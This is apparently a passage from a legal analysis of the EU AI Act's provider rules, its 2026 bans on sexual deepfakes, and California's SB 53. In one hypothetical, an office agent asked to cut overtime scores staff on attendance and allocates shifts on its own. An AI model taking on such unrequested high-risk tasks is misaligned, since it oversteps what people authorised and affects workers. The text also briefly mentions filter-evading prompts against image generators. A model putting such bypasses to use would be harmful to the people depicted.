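The remaining way to become the provider of a high-risk system is to change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without making any technical change to the chat system. By contrast, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the model's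 provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The case is less clear if the company gives the same chat system to all its staff as a general assistant. The human resources department still ranks applicants by hand, but some of its employees have the assistant summarize CVs, and others have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr also describes university teachers who use such an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work themselves. Nobody in either case decided to deploy a recruitment or grading system. Treating such uses as a change of intended purpose would make many employers and universities providers of high-risk systems, perhaps without their noticing. But if such uses never counted, an employer could avoid the rules by letting its staff decide how to use the assistant. A reasonable test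 might be whether the assistant's comparison starts to determine who gets an interview, but a company would have to know what its staff were doing to apply it.

The answer also depends on how the vendor markets the assistant. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising shows the system screening applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It points out that many providers advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

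When a company gives its staff an AI assistant, the vendor's description of what the assistant is for determines who must do the conformity assessment, even if the software is identical. If the vendor advertises the assistant for hiring, it is already high-risk when the company buys it. The vendor is the provider, and the company can use it for hiring as a deployer. If the vendor excludes hiring from all its documents, a company that builds a hiring tool on the assistant becomes the provider and must do the assessment itself.

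### What makes a modification substantial

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment.

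The idea of substantial modification comes from EU product law. According to Schnurr, the Commission's "Blue Guide," a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, treats a modified product as new if three conditions hold. First, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, it must create a different kind of hazard or increase the risk. Third, somebody must then supply the product or put it into service. If the product counts as new, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on parts the change did not affect. Software updates can count as ordinary maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

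The AI Act's definition of substantial modification is broader than the Blue Guide's in one respect, because it does not require the risk to increase. Schnurr notes that such a modification could even make a high-risk system no longer high-risk. A change that makes a tool more accurate could in principle require a new assessment if the provider had not planned for it, although regulators would have little reason to insist on one if the tool had clearly become safer.

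Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented are not substantial modifications. Suppose the vendor of a recruitment tool documents that the tool will retrain every month on new applications, that its accuracy must stay above a stated level, and that the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted must stay below two percentage points. Monthly retraining within those limits would need no new assessment, but an update that pushed the gap to five points would fall outside the plan.

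This gives providers what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start, because the provider has to show that every planned version meets the requirements, but it leaves more room for later changes. A narrow one is cheaper but makes it more likely that a customer who adjusts the system will become its provider. For most Annex III systems, the original provider writes this assessment itself, and a customer would be wise to read it before changing the system.

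Under Recital 177 of the original Act, a "significant change" to a system covered by the existing-systems exemption is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a system that went on sale before the rules applied may have no conformity assessment, and so no list of planned changes to compare the new version with.

### A recruitment tool and its changes

Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. Later, the retailer's human resources department also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. For this it enters performance reviews and attendance records, types of data the vendor never used to train or test the tool. The department also adds a feature that analyzes video recordings of candidates and recommends who would suit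 the position.

If the vendor did not plan for any of this, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider. Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment, and both the new data and the video feature could affect accuracy and bias. If the video feature inferred candidates' emotions, one of the Act's bans might also apply.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. In one of Schnurr's variants, the retailer adds no data or features but starts using the tool for every job it advertises, from warehouse manager to accountant. The purpose is still recruitment, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether expanding within one listed use is a substantial modification. There is a fairly good argument that it is, because the definition refers to the purpose the provider assessed, and an intended purpose includes the specific context of use. A vendor that checked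 whether the tool could rank applicants for shelf-stacking jobs has not shown that it can rank applicants for accounting jobs. The argument would fail if the vendor's documents described the purpose simply as "recruitment," though the vendor would then have needed to test the tool more widely.

The retailer might instead retrain the tool periodically on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool's performance may change slightly for some demographic groups relative to others. If the vendor planned for such retraining and set limits, as in the two-point example above, the retailer can probably keep retraining within those limits. If the vendor did not, even routine retraining might make the retailer a provider, but only if the change in performance was large enough to affect compliance.

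Or the retailer might change no code or data, and only use the vendor's settings to adjust how much weight the tool gives each criterion and to lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor foresaw that customers would use these settings, but it may not have assessed every combination. For example, a retailer that gave most of the weight to uninterrupted employment could put many mothers at a disadvantage. The safest design is probably for the vendor to block combinations it has not tested.

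In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. The vendor remains the provider, so the open question is whether it must assess the tool again. If the new version comes from the same pre-training run as the old one, the Commission would regard it as the same model. The recruitment tool could still become a new system, because the rules for systems depend on what the change does to the tool. This is a strength of those rules, because they can cover a change that takes little compute but has large effects, which a compute threshold would miss.

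They deal less well with gradual change. Suppose each monthly update lowers the share of applicants over 50 who reach the shortlist by half a percentage point. No single update looks important, but after two years the share has fallen by 12 points. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require periodic checks on whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to the compliance burden. Limiting the total change from the version the vendor originally assessed, rather than the change in each update, would achieve much the same thing.

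*Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which are on its list of planned documents, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Commission appears not to have published them by early December 2026. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Draft guidance under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, is another possible model. That guidance treats an update as substantial if it introduces new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. However, the concrete examples it calls for would help smaller vendors at least as much.

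### Four linked systems in a hospital

Changing one AI system can also affect another that nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors to care for surgical patients. The risk-scoring system estimates a patient's chance of death or a major complication within 30 days. The anesthesia system suggests doses during the operation, and suggests more cautious doses for patients with high risk scores. The ward-monitoring system tracks vital signs afterwards and uses the score to set how readily it sounds an alarm. The bed-management system helps allocate intensive-care beds and plan discharges, partly based on the ward-monitoring system's estimate of whether a patient will get worse.

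The vendor of the risk-scoring system now recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor declared this type of update in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The other vendors have changed nothing.

Suppose the old version gave a patient a risk of 12 percent, and the ward-monitoring system uses sensitive alarm settings for anyone above 10 percent. The new version more accurately gives the same patient 8 percent, so the patient now gets the less sensitive settings that the hospital uses to spare nurses from false alarms. But the monitoring vendor chose the 10 percent cutoff using the old scores, and a patient who scores 8 percent on the new scale may be just as ill as one who scored 12 percent on the old. The alarm may sound later than it should, and the bed-management system may then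 suggest sending the patient home too early. Improving the risk score could therefore make the patient's care worse, even though each vendor may have complied with the Act.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat several AI systems as one when deciding whether they are high-risk, if they form a larger system and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise a company could split a high-risk system into harmless-looking pieces. However, this passage covers Annex III uses, and a hospital's medical systems mostly come under the product laws in Annex I. It also does not cover who must reassess the combination when one part changes.

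If the same approach did apply, the hospital might be the provider of the combined system, because it connected the parts and put them into use. It would then have to assess how the parts work together, and few hospitals could do that without a lot of help from the vendors. The Act also has more modest tools. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Article 25(4) requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of AI systems or components it uses. An agreement requiring the vendor of the risk-scoring system to warn the other vendors before recalibrating would have prevented most of the trouble. But the four vendors have separate contracts with the hospital and may have none with each other.

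### What the original provider still owes

When a customer becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system." In the recruitment example, the vendor would no longer be the provider of the retailer's modified version, but would presumably remain the provider of the copies it sold to other customers.

The original provider must still cooperate with the new one. Under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. The retailer would struggle to assess its modified tool without this help, since it has probably never seen how the vendor trained the original. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or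 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

A provider can opt out of cooperating by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system." This makes most sense for a general-purpose assistant that a customer might turn into a recruiting tool. If a tool is already high-risk, its provider probably has to cooperate whatever the contract says, because it makes little sense to forbid customers to make the tool high-risk.

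The opt-out is poorly worded. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk, "this paragraph shall not apply" to a provider that has opted out. Read literally, this cancels the whole of Article 25(2), including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. A vendor that forbade high-risk uses could then remain a provider of a system that a customer made high-risk anyway. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this. The rest of the sentence containing the opt-out refers only to the duties to cooperate and hand over documents, so a court would probably limit the opt-out to those duties.

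The effect of an opt-out is also unclear. Article 25(4), which requires written agreements with suppliers, has no similar exception, so Schnurr asks whether a vendor that has opted out might still owe help when its system becomes part of a high-risk one. The Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the vendor about a modification, so a vendor that serves thousands of companies online may not learn that it has a duty to cooperate until somebody asks for the documents.

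### When the AI Office supervises a system

The split between national authorities and the AI Office is awkward when one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it. Article 75, as amended in 2026, therefore gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of a system, such as ChatGPT, when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

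Exceptions apply to systems related to the products in Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Recruitment is not an exception, so the AI Office supervises a hiring tool that a model developer builds on its own model and sells. If a small software company builds an equivalent tool on the same model, a national authority supervises it. An employer that uses either tool remains under national supervision, unless it belongs to the same group as the provider.

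A change of provider under Article 25(1) could also change the supervisor. If a retailer turned a model developer's chat assistant into a recruiting tool, the retailer would become the tool's provider. Because the retailer did not develop the model, supervision of the tool would presumably pass from the AI Office to a national authority, while the AI Office would still supervise the model. If the tool discriminated against older applicants, the two regulators would have to work out whether the cause lay in the model or in what the retailer had built on it.

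The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaches the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. The European Parliament and Council say the AI Office should get adequate resources for this work, but leave the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

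### Agents whose purpose emerges in use

The Act defines all these roles on the assumption that a person or company decides what a system is for. Schnurr argues that this assumption fits AI agents badly. A general-purpose agent with access to a company's files and software might take steps that contribute to a high-risk purpose, even though nobody deployed it for that purpose.

Suppose a store manager tells an office agent to reduce next month's overtime bill. The agent checks attendance records, scores employees on how reliably they turn up, and gives the highest scorers the best shifts. Annex III lists allocating work based on individual behavior as a high-risk use. But the vendor sold the agent as a general office assistant, and the manager asked only for lower costs. Under Article 25(1), a third party can become the provider by modifying a system's intended purpose. The manager did not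 knowingly do this, and the agent cannot become a provider because it is not a person. A high-risk system may therefore be in operation without anyone having the provider's duties.

If the employer is responsible for what it lets an agent do, as it is for what it lets an employee do, that is a good reason to make it pay for any harm. It is a weaker reason to call the employer a provider, because a provider's main duties come before the system goes into use, when nobody at the company knew that the system would be scoring employees.

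The European Commission's draft guidelines deal with agents only briefly. They would treat an agent's linked actions and components as one system if together they serve "an intended high-risk purpose." This would stop a vendor from arguing that reading attendance records, calculating scores and filling in a timetable are three harmless tasks. It does not help with the overtime example, because the purpose must still be intended. Under the draft, a system is not high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose includes none of the listed uses.

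The passage on broad marketing goes further and closes much of the gap. A vendor that sells an agent as able to run any office task, without excluding the management of staff, would be treated as intending that use too, especially if the use was feasible and foreseeable. The vendor would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. But most general-purpose agents can feasibly do something on the Annex III list, so their vendors would have to either assess them as high-risk or exclude those uses in every document. Schnurr warns that rules for general-purpose systems should not make the high-risk class too large, because the Act was meant to reserve its strictest requirements for a limited set of uses.

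Even if the vendor had consistently ruled out staff management in writing, the agent could still score the employees, and it would apparently remain outside the high-risk rules. The vendor must consider foreseeable misuse only when assessing a system that counts as high-risk. A better rule might accept an exclusion only if the vendor also took reasonable technical steps to enforce it, such as blocking the agent's access to personnel files by default. An employer that switched off the restriction would then have made a recognizable decision, so it would be much fairer to treat that employer as the provider.

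The Commission could still adopt something of this kind. Its draft is not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to say who becomes the provider when an agent takes on a high-risk task by itself.

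## The EU bans on practices, including the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright, so a company cannot make them legal by assessing risks or keeping documentation. A practice here means *placing an AI system on the market* (supplying it in the EU for the first time), *putting it into service* (supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own system), or using it. The bans therefore apply to what a person or company does with certain kinds of system, and a developer does not break any of them just by having such a system on its own computers.

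Most of the bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The ban on real-time facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places covers only use, so companies may still sell these systems to the police. The police may use them only under limited exceptions with strict legal and procedural safeguards, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

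### An older ban: social scoring

The original bans, including one on social scoring, took effect on February 2, 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Social scoring means rating people over a period of time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. Article 5(1)(c) bans it only if the score leads to worse treatment that either occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

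If a city scored its residents on parking fines and overdue library books, then moved low scorers to the bottom of the waiting list for day care, that would very probably be illegal, because neither has anything to do with day care. If the city used the same software and parking fines to decide who gets a parking permit, that might well be legal. Legality depends on how the city uses the score, which the vendor of a general scoring program may never find out.

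The clause on social scoring does not specify what such a vendor must do to prevent illegal uses. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the original bans distinguish between providers and deployers, but they are not binding, according to *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. For the 2026 bans on sexual material, Article 5 itself sets separate tests for providers and deployers. The distinction matters more for an image generator, because the same product can make a birthday card or a fake nude of a colleague, and its provider can do a lot to prevent the fake nude.

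### How the new bans came about

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, mainly to simplify the rules. In late December, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained picture-editing features, and users made and shared large numbers of sexual deepfakes of women and girls. According to iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, investigations into X began almost immediately under the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law.

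The EU therefore already had some relevant law, but most of it applied after somebody had made the images. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that the existing rules leave victims to find and report the material. They also argue that the strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, although most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. "Associated with" is broad here, because many results were old search records that might never have led to an image, and only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. But 22 members had pages that put their biography or official portrait next to a link to an AI tool for making such images.

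Spain proposed adding a ban to Article 5. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document from early March, contains other governments' responses. Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package. Slovenia also supported the aim but warned against duplicating existing EU laws. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions to the package because they could delay changes that companies needed to know about before August.

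Ireland wanted to prohibit AI systems that "enable the generation" of the material, and warned that careless drafting could have unintended consequences. A ban with that wording could cover nearly all good image generators, because almost any of them can produce a realistic naked body if nothing prevents it. The final law is narrower, and its recitals state that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images.

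The Council added a ban to its version on March 13, and the Parliament had already approved a similar one, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal* (2026). The two institutions reached a political agreement in May, which the Commission announced in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. The Parliament held its final vote on June 16, according to Clubic's *Loi sur l'IA* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports the result as 423 to 57. The bans have applied since December 2, 2026, less than a year after the Grok scandal.

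### What material the bans cover

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added two points to the list in Article 5(1). Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The person must consent to the generation or manipulation itself, so having posed for a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI-made video.

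"Realistic" refers to the person, not the setting, so the ban would cover a believable nude of a real politician on the moon but not a cartoon. It also excludes realistic pictures in which the person is partly undressed but no intimate parts are visible. For example, point (ba) does not cover a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini, even if she finds it humiliating.

Paragraph 1b excludes edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts or change the nature of the sexual activity. The ban therefore covers removing any remaining clothes from a nude photograph, but not brightening it.

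Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier EU directive. It applies even without an identifiable victim, and consent makes no difference. INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that AI tools can make such material without starting from a photograph of a real child. The only exception applies where national law recognizes a "without right" defense, which protects people who handle the material for a legitimate reason. The recitals give police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban as examples. A company's safety testers would need to check that the country they work in recognizes such a defense.

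### Separate tests for providers and deployers

Paragraph 1a limits when each act is illegal under points (ba) and (bb). Without it, those points would seem to ban any system that ever produced one of these images.

A provider breaks the ban in either of two cases. One is that generating the material is the system's intended purpose. The other has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material a reasonably foreseeable outcome.
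- The outcome is reproducible.
- Nobody needs to make a significant technical modification to get it.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the material. The quality of the safeguards makes no difference to the deployer's position, and neither does what the provider intended the system for. One party can therefore be in breach without the other:

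| What happens | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A website operator gets around a generator's good safeguards to make sexual deepfakes for sale | No breach | Breach |
| An advertising agency makes shoe ads with a generator that lacks adequate safeguards | Breach | No breach |
| The website operator uses that unsafe generator for its deepfakes | Breach | Breach |
| A well-protected generator produces a nude of a real person by accident | No breach | No breach |

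The second row assumes that prohibited images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the unsafe generator. If they are, the provider is in breach even if no customer has made such an image yet. A regulator can therefore act before there is a victim, which the older rules on removing content did not allow.

It is less clear whether the ban on use applies to private individuals. Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, as does Alexandersson (2026) in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights site. But paragraph 1a refers to a "deployer," and the definition of that term excludes personal use. A teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photo is probably not a deployer. A regulator might argue that such serious abuse of another person is not purely personal, but the definition makes no such exception.

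If the definition does exclude the teenager, national criminal law has to deal with the case. Alexandersson concedes that in practice it usually will. An EU directive on violence against women already requires member states to make sharing such deepfakes a crime by June 2027. The app's provider could still be in breach of Article 5, whoever its users were.

### A "nudify" app

A *nudify* app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Its provider is the easiest case, because the app's intended purpose is to produce the prohibited output. The ban applies whether the provider trained the model itself, downloaded one, or paid to use another company's over the internet.

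Advertising counts toward a system's intended purpose, so a disclaimer that the app is for art, or only for pictures of consenting adults, would help little if the provider's advertisements showed before-and-after photographs of women. Pages like those of the 22 members of the European Parliament would also be useful evidence if the provider was behind them. Even if the provider won the argument about purpose, it would still have to show adequate safeguards, which an app that undresses anyone on request lacks.

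Consent is a more serious defense. A tool made for performers who want AI-generated nudes of themselves could be legal. Under the recitals, its provider should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox confirming that "everyone in this photo agrees" would hardly be enough, because the person ticking it may be the abuser. Alexandersson objects that a tool can hardly determine whether somebody has consented. This is true of an app that accepts any photograph, but the provider could require the person depicted to verify their identity and agree before the app generates anything. If that is too expensive, the provider can leave out the function.

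### A general image generator with filters

A general image generator is harder to judge, because almost all its uses are legal and no filter works every time. Suppose its provider removed sexual images from the training data, trained the model to refuse requests for nudes of real people, and added a program that checks each picture before the user sees it. Before launch, testers try 10,000 times to get a prohibited image. Three attempts succeed, but none succeeds again when repeated. The provider has a good argument that the output is not reproducible and that its safeguards are adequate.

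A month later somebody posts a phrase that gets past the filters six times out of ten. Anyone can now reproduce the output, and once the provider has heard about the phrase, it can no longer call the output unforeseeable. The provider probably still complies if it blocks the phrase quickly and looks for similar ones, but probably not if it does nothing for three months. Article 5 sets no deadline. Shultz and colleagues point out that new rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours, but those rules concern particular images, and repairing a model's behavior can take longer than deleting a file.

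The article and its recitals also set slightly different standards. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while Recital 12 accepts measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose users of a popular service make 200,000 attempts a month to undress real people. If its safeguards stop 99.9 percent of them, about 200 images still get through. A provider would want its safeguards judged by the percentage blocked rather than by the 200 images that would matter to a victim. The recital supports the provider's view because it refers to likelihood, although a recital cannot override an article. Counting images could also lead to the odd result that a service is banned for having many users while a smaller one with the same filters is legal.

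The provider must also consider foreseeable ways around its safeguards, so a filter that blocks the word "naked" but accepts a common misspelling would not be adequate. A provider also could not rely on its terms of service alone, although the recitals list usage restrictions as one measure.

The duty to correct misuse fits awkwardly with the acts that Article 5 bans, because a provider places a system on the market at one moment but can correct misuse only afterwards. It is more sensible to read offering an online service to new users as a continuing act than as a single event at launch. On a very strict reading, a provider whose filters were adequate at launch could let them become outdated without breaking the ban, and an app launched in 2024 would not be covered because it reached the market before the ban existed. A court is unlikely to accept either argument, because the duty to correct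 observed misuse would then have almost no effect.

### Openly released weights

Suppose a company trains an image model and publishes its weights. A programmer downloads them, trains an adapter on a few thousand nude photographs, adds an interface, and puts the result online as a nudify app. The programmer is the provider of the app and clearly in breach. Publishing the app as open source would not change this, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover systems banned by Article 5.

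The company that released the weights may also be in breach, depending first on what counts as a "significant technical modification". The Act does not define this phrase, which differs from both the "substantial modification" of a high-risk system and the Commission's one-third compute threshold for modified models.

A modification can be judged by its effect or by the skill and work it took. Judged by effect, the adapter looks significant, because it turned a model that could not produce convincing nudes into one that could. But any successful removal of safeguards has a large effect, so this test would nearly always excuse the original company. Under the second test, if the company's only safeguard was a separate filter that a user could disable by deleting one line of code, deleting that line would hardly be a significant modification, however large the effect. The second test fits the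 law better, because Article 5 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse. It would also give the company a good reason to remove sexual images from the training data, since users cannot undo that by deleting a line.

Ready-made adapters complicate this test. Training one takes some work, but once somebody posts it, thousands of others can add it with a click. Recital 12 makes some allowance for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it specifically mentions open-source releases. The provider might be able to do little more than report the adapter to its hosting site and improve the next release of its own system.

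### Whether the ban covers a bare model

Article 5 may not apply to published weights at all. Points (ba) and (bb) cover placing an "AI system" on the market, and under Recital 97 of the original Act, a model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. A company that published only weights could therefore argue that it had not placed a system on the market.

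The text also gives good reason to think that lawmakers had such companies in mind. Paragraph 1a refers to a system's training and architecture, which the model's developer largely determines. The safeguards in Recital 12 include cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse requests, and a small company that builds an app on somebody else's model can do little about either. The reference to open-source releases supports the same reading, although developers publish complete systems as open source too.

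Alexandersson considers it uncertain whether the ban covers distributing weights. But he also writes that anyone who fine-tunes an open model or makes an adapter to undress people is the provider of a banned system, and that sharing those files is illegal. These claims seem too confident. An adapter cannot generate an image without the model it modifies, so it is even further from being a complete system than the model is. A hobbyist who shares an adapter for free might also argue that sharing it is not "placing on the market," which under the Act requires commercial activity but not payment.

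The literal text of the ban probably excludes a company that only publishes weights. Most large developers also offer a website, an app or a demonstration page, and these are systems. The exclusion would therefore matter most for models from smaller developers. Unless such a model counts as posing systemic risk, the rules for general-purpose models require no safeguards against misuse. A developer could then release an image model that readily produced nudes of real people and leave the responsibility to whoever first built an app with it.

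In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of nine leading image tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request. The study also found that only 3 percent had any moderation. A tool of this kind that runs in a browser is a system, and a plain request involves no technical modification, so its provider would now have great difficulty defending it. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" sites that link to nudify tools without supplying them.

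The Commission may answer some of these questions in guidelines on the new bans. It published a draft on December 2 and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027.

### Penalties and first enforcement

A company that breaks any of the bans in Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These limits are more than twice those for most other breaches. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

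For small and medium-sized companies, however, the maximum fine is whichever figure is lower. A nudify company with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, which it might accept as a business expense. An order to withdraw the app would probably hurt it more. Regulators would first have to find the company, which is difficult if its owners are anonymous and outside the EU.

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The AI Office would handle Grok, because X is a very large platform, while a national authority would normally handle a small app built on another company's open-weight model. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. The same conduct may be a crime under national law, but member states must avoid punishing anyone twice for it.

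The Commission's first action on December 2 was under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudify apps might reach people through their services and what they had done to prevent it. Article 5 gives the Commission little power over an app store that only distributes somebody else's nudify app, because the store is not the app's provider and does not use the app to make images. However, removing an app from the store may be the quickest way to keep it from most users.

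## California's SB 53: the developer of a frontier model

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to a company because of how much compute went into a model the company trained, and most of the law's duties also depend on the company's revenue. What customers use the model for doesn't affect whether the law applies. By contrast, anyone who sells a nudify app in the EU breaks the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, whatever the size of the model inside the app.

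SB 53 replaced SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify." Under this approach, the state lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and tries to check it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written shortly before the bill became law, calls it "much narrower" than SB 1047. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't specify how safe a model must be.

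### Four definitions, one inside another

The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), starts with the *foundation model*, which it defines as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is close to the EU's definition of a general-purpose model.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. If a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for pre-training and 3×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26, so the model qualifies even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

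A *frontier developer* is a person (which includes companies) who has trained or started training a frontier model, and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, months before the model is finished. The definition has no end date, so a company that trained one frontier model and then stopped developing them would apparently still be a frontier developer.

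A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. All their revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a startup with $20 million in sales is large if its parent company sells $2 billion worth of phones. Money raised from investors isn't revenue, so a startup that has raised $3 billion and sold almost nothing is not large, however much it spends on training.

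Whether SB 53 applies thus depends on the model, and its duties fall on the company that trained the model. The pharmacy company with the medicines chatbot has no duties under SB 53 if it only pays to use a frontier model, even if it uses the model to diagnose cancer. The developer's location matters less. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 does not expressly limit its scope to developers based in California.

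### What each developer has to do

The law places its heavier duties on large frontier developers only:

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
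| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about compliance with the framework |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
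| Civil penalty under SB 53's main chapter | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The company decides what to write under each heading, so it could legally publish a weak framework, though anyone could read it. The company has a reason to keep its commitments vague, because the state can fine it for breaking them even if the law did not require it to make them.

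The transparency report is little burden for a smaller frontier developer. It lists the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would publish nearly all of this anyway to market the model. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

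The summaries on internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made this information public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Because it requires these summaries, SB 53 plainly covers a model that its developer never releases, while the AI Act leaves partly open whether it covers such a model.

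The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on speeding up training runs and notices something alarming may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. Legislators also dropped contractors from this protection.

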